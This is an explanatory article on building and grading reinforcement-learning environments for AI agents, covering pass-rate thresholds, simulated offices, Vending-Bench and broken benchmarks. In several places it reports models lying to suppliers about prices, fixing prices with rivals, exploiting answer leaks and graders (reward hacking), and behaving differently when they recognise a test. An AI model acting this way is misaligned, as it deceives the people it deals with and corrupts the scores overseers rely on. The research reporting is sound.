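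The buyers and sellers whom Barber and Denain interviewed would accept harder tasks than Foody's ideal. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Requiring one success is a noisy test. With 64 attempts, it rejects 27% of tasks whose true pass rate is 2% and accepts 27% of those at 0.5%. Doubling the attempts keeps most of the 2% tasks that would have been rejected, but also accepts almost half of those at 0.5%.

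One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. By then, the model has less left to gain from the task, and the lab could use the same compute on harder ones. The formula doesn't explain this cutoff, since nearly every group still contains both passes and failures at 70%.

Interviewees also cared about the spread of difficulties. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting the 0% tasks to become learnable after some training. Another wanted tasks to share skills, and the puzzle experiment shows why that helps. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine obstacles tested. It learned to do so on all nine in 53 runs, and on some of them in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points.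 Similarly, a model that always fails a contract-editing task could learn to pass it by practising on easier contracts that require the same care with superseded instructions.

Published training reports use similar thresholds. For the office-style tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model wrote a simple task along with programs to solve and check it, then made it harder in steps. After RL on the results, DeepSeek kept only tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data, reports using only eight attempts per task and keeping tasks with a pass rate of 10–80%, which means one to six successes. This filter discards about 85% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%, so it would remove most of the tasks that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered barely acceptable.

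### Testing which difficulty works best

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) make the most emphatic case for hard tasks in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They had several models answer each of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems five times, then trained each model on the hardest, middle, easiest or a random tenth of the problems. Accuracy for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose by 34.2 percentage points with the hardest tenth, 29.5 with the random tenth, 26.7 with the middle tenth and 3.5 with the easiest.

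The difference fits the formula, since 34% of groups were mixed in the runs on hard problems, against under 4% in the runs on easy ones. The "hardest" problems were hard only in a relative sense, because the model could sometimes solve a good share of them. Pikus and colleagues add that only the model trained on hard problems improved on AIME 2025, a much harder exam. But that test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% amounts to one more correct answer.

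Training on harder problems can improve a model less. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 30.9 on five tests before RL. Its average rose to 37.6 after training on a full set of problems, 38.1 after training on one medium-difficulty subset, and only 31.9 after training on one of the hard subsets. Medium difficulty did not guarantee a better result, since two other medium subsets produced smaller gains than the full set.

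Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, changed the target difficulty during training. They used a small model and the same grade-school problems, and had the model attempt each problem eight times to decide whether to train it on that problem.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection by difficulty | 64.4% |
| Always problems at 37.5–62.5% | 64.5% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed at the start | 65.2% |
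| Easy to hard in stages, ending at 25–50% | 65.9% |
| The same stages, continuing to 12.5–37.5% | 64.1% |

In all three repetitions of the experiment, making the problems somewhat harder improved results, but making them harder still undid the gain. The best and worst results differed by less than two points, though, and the simple fixed order achieved over half of the improvement. A more important weakness for vendors is that a fixed order doesn't adjust as problems become easier or harder for the model during training. In a separate run, Li and colleagues followed 270 problems that began in the middle band, and only 56 (21%) were still there at the end. A vendor that measures pass rates on a released model is estimating how hard a task will be for the lab's next model, and that estimate will become outdated. The team that trained ZAYA1-8B measured pass rates again between major stages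 and removed the tasks that had become too easy.

Two other studies suggest that the exact target matters less than avoiding the extremes. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with rubrics on tasks with pass rates of 10–30%, 20–50% or 40–60%. The 20–50% band did best on general questions, and the 40–60% band did best on a legal benchmark, where all three were within 1.6 points of one another. The hardest band, 10–30%, was the weakest overall, but it had only 3,500 examples, while the others had about 8,000. A stricter filter likewise leaves a vendor with fewer tasks to sell.

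*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested different target success rates in 24 training runs of a very small model. A filter targeting problems with a 25% chance of success gave no gain over ordinary GRPO, and under a stricter grader it finished 2.8 points behind a filter targeting 50%. Foody's ideal of one or two successes in 16 may still be right for long professional tasks, but these experiments, mostly on short mathematics problems and all on small models, don't support aiming for pass rates that low.

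### Tasks that nobody passes

A pass rate of zero can mean that a task is too hard or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task at 0% is acceptable only if another annotator has completed it without seeing the reference answer (a "blind solve"). A successful blind solve shows that the instructions and files are sufficient and that the grader accepts at least one answer other than the author's.

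Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* how much this check is needed. They audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of software tasks taken from real projects, in which hidden tests decide whether a repair succeeds. Two AI models looked for tests that might reject a correct repair, then wrote alternative repairs to see whether the tests did so. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had this defect, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one of the unsolved tasks, adding one missing sentence to the instructions raised the score from zero to seven successes out of eight.

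Zhang and colleagues tested whether discarding every task at 0% is a simple way to clean a collection. They trained the same model on four sets of 512 tasks and measured the average gain on two coding benchmarks. The original tasks added 1.4 points and the audited tasks added 3.9. When they replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with others that the model sometimes solved, the gain was 0.9. With three runs per set, the difference between 0.9 and 1.4 is well within the noise, but the filter clearly helped much less than the audit.

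The filter failed even though it produced the highest share of mixed groups of the three sets, about 71%, compared with 66% for the audited tasks. Faulty tasks that a model never solves waste computing but barely affect the model, since their groups are almost never mixed. But a filter based on pass rates keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, and those do affect it. In one such task, the instructions required a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, while the hidden test accepted only the exact sentence from the original project. Several attempts added a suitable warning and failed, and GRPO reinforced the ones that happened to reproduce the sentence. A pass rate in the ideal range is therefore weak evidence that a task is good, because it shows only that the scores differ, which can also happen because the task is faulty.

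### Getting a first success

Some tasks with a 0% success rate are sound but too hard for the model, and ordinary training makes few of them solvable. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 2,000 problems, and it failed 147 of them in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three-quarters of those 147.

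They then had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions and showed the weaker model part of each one. With no help, the weaker model had a 2.2% chance of solving one of these problems within eight attempts. The chance rose to 34% with the first quarter of the solution, 54% with half and 85% with all of it. Training began with a lot of help and withdrew it as the model succeeded with less. Trained on 128 of the problems, the model averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 and 36.8% before training. The method reduces the work by less than these figures suggest, because finding those 128 problems took 128,000 attempts and the stronger model's solutions contained information that ordinary GRPO never received.

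A model that fails a long task may have gone wrong at only one point, so it may not need a full solution, which takes a lot of work to produce. Hou and colleagues had a stronger model read a failed attempt, choose a point in it and write three alternative short continuations from there. The weaker model then tried to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation. If any of those attempts succeeded, the weaker model was trained to imitate the continuation that led to it. Of the software tasks it had initially failed, the weaker model came to solve 18.9% with this method, compared with 8.1% with GRPO. A vendor could offer something similar by letting a task start from a partly finished state, such as a spreadsheet with the difficult formula already in place.

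These methods depend on a stronger model, which the leading labs don't have. They can instead use human experts, give the model more attempts or have it review its own failures. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a paper on a Chinese open model, describes using more attempts in mathematics. After training on moderately difficult problems, the model moved to ones that it had failed eight times in a row but solved at least once in 512 attempts. Its score on a competition exam kept rising, while the score of a run that stayed with moderate problems levelled off. The harder stage used only problems with verified answers, a sensible precaution given what Zhang and colleagues found.

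*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes the third route. A small model was trained only on its own reviews of failed attempts at two software tasks, both of which it had initially failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one task 1.75% of the time and the other 3.29%. Those rates are poor, but the second is just above the buyers' minimum, where ordinary RL has some successes to learn from. It is hard to know in advance which tasks will get that far. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that success rates on hard problems often stay at zero for many training steps before the problems abruptly become solvable, so the scores can't be used to tell when a task is close to that point.

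### Uses for tasks outside the range

An evaluation can be useful at much lower scores than training can. On *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), which tests agents on computer tasks that continue in real time, a model called Luna solved 1.0% of tasks at the highest difficulty. That leaves room for better models to show improvement, but tasks this hard would be of little use for comparing weaker models, which might all score zero. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) points out that designers of human exams have long known that a question everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong doesn't separate the candidates. Gym-Anything-RT deals with this problem by offering five levels of difficulty, and Luna solved 15.0% of the tasks at the easiest.

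A lab that uses already-passed tasks to check its checkpoints for damage needs only a few attempts at each. If a model normally passes a task 95% of the time, three attempts should all fail by chance only about once in 8,000 sets of three. RL does cause such losses, at least at the margins of what a model can do, and a lab can't detect them on tasks it has dropped from its collection. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes a box-pushing puzzle that a model solved in 4 of 128 attempts before RL. In four of five training runs, the resulting model failed all 128 attempts.

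A model's successful attempts at a task can also be used to train another model. Hou and colleagues had their stronger model try 3,200 software tasks once each and kept the successful attempts. Imitating them raised a weaker model's score on a separate coding benchmark from 11.2% to 21.5%, while RL on the same tasks raised it to 15.9%. Imitation followed by RL raised it to 24.4%. A second model, which started at 53.2%, reached 57.9% with imitation and 58.4% with RL. A task that is too easy for the leading lab can therefore still be worth selling to a lab further behind, especially if the vendor includes a record of how a better model completed it.

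## Building the simulated workplace

A pass rate is evidence about a model only if the environment behaves the same way on every attempt. To build an environment for office work, a vendor invents a company with enough documents and messages for the work to make sense. It then writes software that lets a model act within the simulated company and resets it after each attempt.

### Files, applications, tools and the reset

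Foody lists three ways for a model to operate a cloned application. One is MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of describing a program's functions to a model. With it, the model can tell a calendar clone to create a meeting at a given time. Another is the command line, where the model types instructions. The third is "computer use", in which the model receives pictures of the screen and returns clicks and keystrokes. The choice affects how much of the application the vendor has to copy. For a model that uses MCP, the calendar clone needs a database of meetings and some functions that read and change it. For a model that uses the screen, it also needs the menus, buttons and pop-up windows.

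An environment's state is everything that an attempt can change, including sent emails, edited files, database records and sometimes the date. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic defines the outcome of an attempt as the state it leaves behind, such as a flight reservation in a database. The vendor therefore has to keep that state where a grader can inspect it.

A reset discards the changed state and restores the original. One common method is to save the starting files and databases once, then launch each attempt from a fresh copy in a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own files and memory. An RL run may have hundreds of containers open at once, and changes made in one shouldn't affect the others. A lab can't subscribe to Salesforce and train its model there because it can't unsend an email to a real customer or return a live service to the same starting point for 16 attempts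 at a task.

Vendors differ in how much they reuse each environment. One office clone can support hundreds of tasks. HANDBOOK.md, which appears in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, tests whether models follow company policy, and each of its tasks has its own environment with internal tools and outside MCP connections. The best model on this test, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%.

### An oil-tanker case, from outline to prompt

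Mercor has published the legal environment that Foody uses as his example, so outsiders can see how it was built. A lawyer outlines the data room from a past project, and models then help write the emails and other files. The outline comes first because the lawyer remembers what was in a particular data room, whereas a model left to invent one would probably fill it with what data rooms usually contain.

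Mercor loads the finished documents into clones of the Google Workspace applications. The model's task is to compare the maximum total liability of two companies, Sterling Oil Tankers International Limited and Cooper Jefferies Energy Corporation, under the Oil and Petroleum Act, taking into account everything in the data room. The prompt doesn't include the relevant clauses, so besides analysing the law, the model must choose what to open, identify which documents bear on liability and decide when it has read enough. The lawyer's rubric lists what an accurate answer contains.

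Foody uses "realism" to mean both that a data room is convincing and that the whole collection of environments matches the mix of work real lawyers do. A flawless oil-tanker case would be of limited use to a lab whose customers mostly need help with leases and employment disputes, so Mercor has experts map out the types of work in a field as well as individual cases.

### A year with a vending machine

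Andon Labs' Vending-Bench needs far fewer documents than Mercor's environment, but each attempt lasts much longer. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from an Andon talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026), compared with 175 or fewer for APEX-Agents, the Mercor collection that includes the oil-tanker case.

The model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather. The location costs $2 a day, and Andon Labs ends the run early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

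The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether models stay coherent through a long stretch of simple work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. Petersson doubted that memory limits had caused these failures, because they had no clear connection with when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up.

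On Latent Space, Andon's founders describe the most famous breakdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to stop trading and keep its remaining money, but the simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging the daily fee. The model reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. Nobody had programmed the FBI to reply, so the model sent increasingly frantic messages, some in capitals. The reaction was absurd, but the environment contributed to it, since a real owner could have given up the location.

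Version 2 includes difficulties that Andon had encountered with real machines. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal, deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Models also have better tools for notes and reminders. Andon now tells them in the prompt that only the year-end bank balance counts.

The harness is deliberately plain, with a loop, clearly described tools and the same instructions for every model. The founders accept that tuning it to each model might improve performance, but they wouldn't know when they had found the best version for any of them. They also admit that even a plain harness may happen to favour one model. A lab buying an environment for training will instead want its model to practise with the tools that the lab's own product provides.

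In practice, one machine can sell only so much, which limits a score in dollars, though one of the founders says such a score never saturates because a model can always make more money. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, and the best model has reached about a quarter of that. The balances below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon's November results.

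| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of the $63,000 human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, but Andon gives a margin of $1,074 for Astra's average, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Andon averages only five or six runs per model, and a single run with Astra costs $810 in fees. The larger differences are more informative, and they don't match differences in coding ability. Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate on Specific Labs' private coding tasks but made far less money than most of the models above.

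Some models lie to get better prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 had just paid $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. If simulated suppliers accept such claims more readily than real ones would, lying works better in the simulation than in real business, and a lab that used the environment for RL would reinforce lying.

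Andon also runs an Arena version, in which several models compete at the same location. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 fixed prices with rivals, or offered to, in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A lab could not observe this behaviour or train against it in a simulation without competitors.

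### Failures that come from the environment

Many failures come from the environment rather than the model. Auriel's guest post for Latent Space about broken environments describes a sales agent that works with a simulated customer database. Under heavy load, the database returns records that are several minutes old. The agent makes sensible decisions based on these records but receives low scores, and it gradually learns to send harmless follow-up emails instead of moving sales forward. A vendor that tests its environment with one attempt at a time may never see this fault, because it appears only when a lab runs many attempts at once.

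An incomplete reset can give the model credit or blame for something it didn't do in that attempt. If the model enters a discount in one attempt and the reset fails to remove it, the next attempt starts with prices that aren't in the prompt.

When a program takes too long to respond, a badly built environment returns a default value instead of an error. The model learns that the action always works immediately, so it never learns to check the result and try again. Auriel also warns against clones with buttons that the real product lacks, because models come to rely on those buttons. Models trained on data without typos or missing fields have trouble with real records.

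Such faults are especially harmful because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If a model would pass a task every time, its attempts should teach it nothing. But if a fault makes one of 16 attempts fail, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, and training makes all the actions in it less likely, although the model did nothing wrong.

Under Auriel's rule, a lab whose environment fails more than 5% of the time should repair it before looking for faults in the model. Even at a 5% failure rate, 56% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one spoiled attempt if failures are independent. Auriel therefore wants the software to stop with an error as soon as something breaks, so that the lab can drop the attempt before training on it. The lab then loses only the computing it spent on that attempt.

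Auriel bases this account on reading thousands of attempts over five years but doesn't count how often each fault occurs. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a well-known command-line benchmark, that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, or 31%. Some defects were in the instructions or graders. Environments can also go wrong after release, when outside software they depend on changes.

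Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed their ranking. A lab that only wanted to rank models could therefore have tolerated most of these defects, but a lab using the tasks for RL would have trained its model on attempts wrongly marked as failures. A vendor looking for tasks that models cannot yet do could have mistaken some of those failures for model weaknesses.

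### The same task on a bigger computer

Scores also depend on the computer that runs the environment. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allocations, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Leading models often differ by less than that on public leaderboards.

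ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises two effects behind the difference. Up to about three times the resources that a task specifies, the extra resources mainly prevent crashes. If a system shuts down a container whenever it exceeds the specified memory, a brief spike can end a good attempt. Beyond three times, the extra resources make the task easier by helping agents solve problems they couldn't solve before, presumably because they can use more demanding methods.

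Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this approach for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Chance can move a score by a similar amount even on the same computer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

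Some buyers want tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%. For tasks near that minimum, computing resources could determine whether a task is worth buying. An attempt that succeeds on the vendor's large machines may run out of memory on the lab's smaller ones, leaving the lab with a task its model never passes. A quoted pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the resource limits and the number of attempts.

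### When the model recognises a simulation

A simulation can work perfectly and still look artificial. Auriel argues in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* that models quickly notice templated data, such as nonsense email addresses that don't use the company's own domain, or the same few services reused in every production-engineering task. The model may then search the web for the answer, write to satisfy the rubric or make little effort. For a copywriting task, Auriel would supply actual brand guidelines, material on real competitors and performance figures for earlier advertisements.

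Auriel offers no measurements, but other evidence suggests that models look up answers when they can. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model may have taken the fix because it was available, without suspecting a test. Either way, a vendor that borrows a public project should make sure the model can't access the answer.

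*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment whose result differs from what Auriel warns about. Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of attempts in an environment designed to tempt it. Adding one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose share went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one environment and took a couple of days, but it suggests that recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would, which would make it harder for a lab to predict how the model will behave at work.

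Anthropic's own audits don't show which effect is more common. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse.

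In Vending-Bench, Fable 5.2's suspicions seem to have cost it money. According to 新智元, the model remembered from Andon's paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed price sensitivity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things, and Andon says caution explains only part of its low score.

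Some of the model's suspicions were correct, since Andon's public description of version 2 mentions dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. A lab's private environment has no published paper that could end up in the model's training data, but templated data could still reveal that the environment is simulated.

### From the simulation to real shops

Andon has also let models run real businesses. By August 2025, it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. Models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could ask for items over Slack. Andon's staff would help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

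Real customers were much less orderly than simulated ones. At Anthropic's office, a manipulated election briefly made a human the chief executive of the vending business. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal talked another machine's agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Vending-Bench has simulated customers who demand refunds, but they can only try tricks that a programmer has thought of.

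Larger shops have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (May 2026) gave an upbeat account of a Stockholm café's first two weeks under an agent called Mona, but curiosity can fill a new café for that long. By September, Slashdot was relaying a report from the news site SFGate that Andon's AI-run San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

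The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money within 77 hours, $2,742 in total. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports 12 sales, 11 of them by Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but still came first, because it spent so little that it lost only $89 per business on average, against $203 for Fable 5.2. Astra also applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away.

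These losses don't show that the Vending-Bench results are wrong, because the businesses were different and a new company often pays for advertising well before it earns anything. But Vending-Bench is easier in one way, because it generates customers for a stocked machine, whereas a real online business has to find its own. A score in dollars can also reward inactivity in some environments. A model that does nothing in Vending-Bench runs out of money after 250 days of fees, but one that had done nothing in the newer trial would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses.

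### How good a clone has to be

A clone can be useful without being an exact copy. Vending-Bench reduces a business to emails, tools and a calculation of sales, yet models' results on it differ by thousands of dollars. For V3.2, DeepSeek had an automated agent build the 1,827 environments as well as the tasks in them. For a lab that needs variety, many simple clones may be more useful than one exact copy of Salesforce.

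Kang and colleagues' experiment offers some support for cheap environments. After RL in general-purpose synthetic environments, their small model solved nine more of the 164 customer-service tasks than before. With a single adapter trained instead in environments built around its weaknesses, it solved only four more than that. But the benchmark is a simulation, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to work with real customers.

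Auriel complains that many environments are broken software, which a lab may have to throw away after it has ruined a training run. This is compatible with the case for cheap clones. A vendor can leave out most of an application's menus with little loss to the model if no task needs them. But saving changes, reporting errors and restoring the starting state need to work properly, because faults in them change what the model learns.

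Nobody has published how many commercial clones are defective. The closest figure comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a publicly inspectable benchmark in which 31% of tasks were faulty. The public can't inspect products sold under exclusive contracts, though the labs that pay for them have good reason to test them.

A lab can catch many of the mechanical faults with little effort by replaying the same fixed sequence of actions in several hundred copies of the environment at once, then resetting them and doing it again. No model is involved, so unless the environment includes deliberate randomness, every copy should end in the same state, and any difference must come from the software. To find out whether the invented company resembles a real one, the lab still needs someone who has done the job to look through the files and try the task.

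## Grading the work so that a high score means success

A grader that rewards the wrong attempts can spoil a training run even if the simulated company runs without a fault. Barber and Denain asked buyers and sellers what makes an environment good, and the most consistent answer was resistance to reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the work the task calls for. For example, a model might look up the published answer or do only enough to pass the grader's checks. One founder said that checking whether a grader can be exploited in this way takes "many many iterations".

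### What each kind of grader can check

For coding tasks, the usual grader is a set of software tests. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark made from issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects, uses two sets. One fails on the original code and passes once the model has fixed the issue. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so it catches fixes that break something else. The model has access to neither. Tests run quickly and cheaply, but they check only what their author thought of. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at AI-written code that had passed human-written tests. It estimated, very roughly by its own account, that the code still needed 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept it. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours on the whole job.

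A grader for office work usually inspects the state that the attempt left behind. It can reward failure if it checks something that only stands in for the result. Auriel describes a customer-support environment that rewards the model when a ticket changes from open to resolved. The model learns to click "resolve" even when the customer still has the problem, because that is the fastest way to a reward. The grader also has to check what should have stayed the same. Otherwise, a model asked to cancel one booking could pass by cancelling every booking on the account.

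When a trusted program already does the job, the grader can run it alongside the model's version and compare the results, as GBA Eval does with game frames. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long coding tasks, compares a model's C compiler with an established one in 896 tests. The method works well when only one output is right. It suits contracts badly, since two lawyers can redline a clause differently and both be right. It also treats the trusted program's bugs as correct, and it fails if the model can submit the trusted program as its own work.

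Most professional work has neither tests nor a reference program, so a judging model scores it against a rubric. The rubric's author has to foresee what good answers look like. Foody says that for a slide deck this means thinking through ten different decks that could all work and dozens of possible mistakes. A good deck that takes an approach the author didn't foresee may lose points, and a memo that mentions the right clause but misreads it may gain some. Scores can also be too coarse. Auriel warns about reward functions that round both a great action and a mediocre one to +1.0, so that training can't favour the better one.

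Vendors can combine graders to cover each one's weaknesses. For SWE-Marathon tasks that ask for a working product, such as a chat application, ordinary tests check the functions while an agent uses the product on screen and judges the interface. The attempt receives the lower of the two scores, so good functions can't make up for an unusable interface. But a mistake by either grader can fail good work.

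### Two errors and their arithmetic

A grader can pass bad work or fail good work. Passing bad work is especially damaging on hard tasks, because most attempts are bad.

Suppose that a model truly succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and that the grader passes every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The grader passes the 50 good ones and, on average, 47.5 of the bad ones. Almost half the reward (49%) therefore goes to attempts that failed. With a true pass rate p and a false-pass rate f, the general formula is:

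wrong share of passes = f(1 − p) ÷ [p + f(1 − p)]

| True pass rate | Wrong share if f = 5% | Wrong share if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% | 16% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 30% | 10% | 2% |

Buyers who accept tasks with pass rates of 2–3% therefore need far better graders than buyers who train on tasks at 30%. GRPO can't correct grading errors. If a group of 16 attempts contains one real success and one false pass, both get an advantage of +2.65, so training reinforces them equally.

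How much harm false passes do depends on whether they have anything in common. If a judging model makes random mistakes, the attempts that benefit differ from one another, and reinforcing them mostly adds noise. A shortcut that works every time is worse, because the model takes it more often after each update, and the 49% share grows as training continues.

False passes also make tasks look easier than they are. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of attempts at an impossible task, the task's measured pass rate is 5%, which meets the buyers' minimum.

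A test that fails good work makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model does a job properly 60% of the time, but the hidden test accepts only one exact wording, as in the SWE-Gym task about an outdated feature. If one in ten of the good attempts uses that wording, the measured pass rate is 6%. That is just inside Foody's ideal range, so the vendor sees a weakness that labs would pay to fix.

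### When the model is right and the test is wrong

The best-known evidence of false gaps comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already cleaned up the original SWE-bench to make SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining problems were holding scores back.

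OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem that any of them flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the instructions never mentioned, and another 5.1% had various other faults.

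One task was to improve how a diagram tool handled type information. The tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a working solution that used a different name failed immediately. Another task was based on a fix for three separate bugs, and its tests checked all three even though the instructions described only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. But the 59.4% is the relevant figure for a vendor looking for capability gaps, because training tasks built around o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified would have been based on a faulty test more often than not.

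Faulty problems can also inflate a model's score. If nobody could solve those 82, no score could exceed about 84%, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the instructions left out. The model passed because its training data had included the answer, which gives labs a reason to prefer tasks built from private material.

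OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, which classed 200 (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for a single space, but the hidden test required two.

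Leading models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named it in only 4.1%. On other broken tasks, models may have known or found the expected answer.

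### When the test passes bad work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failures, so it could hardly have found tests that were too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to write wrong solutions that would pass. This worked for 28.5% of a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and for 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments for training. These are not the formula's false-pass rates, since a model may never produce the wrong solution that Rajan's system wrote. But across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on tasks with weak tests than on sound tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Either weak tests let bad work through in practice, or tasks with weak tests tend to be easier in ways the difficulty ratings miss.

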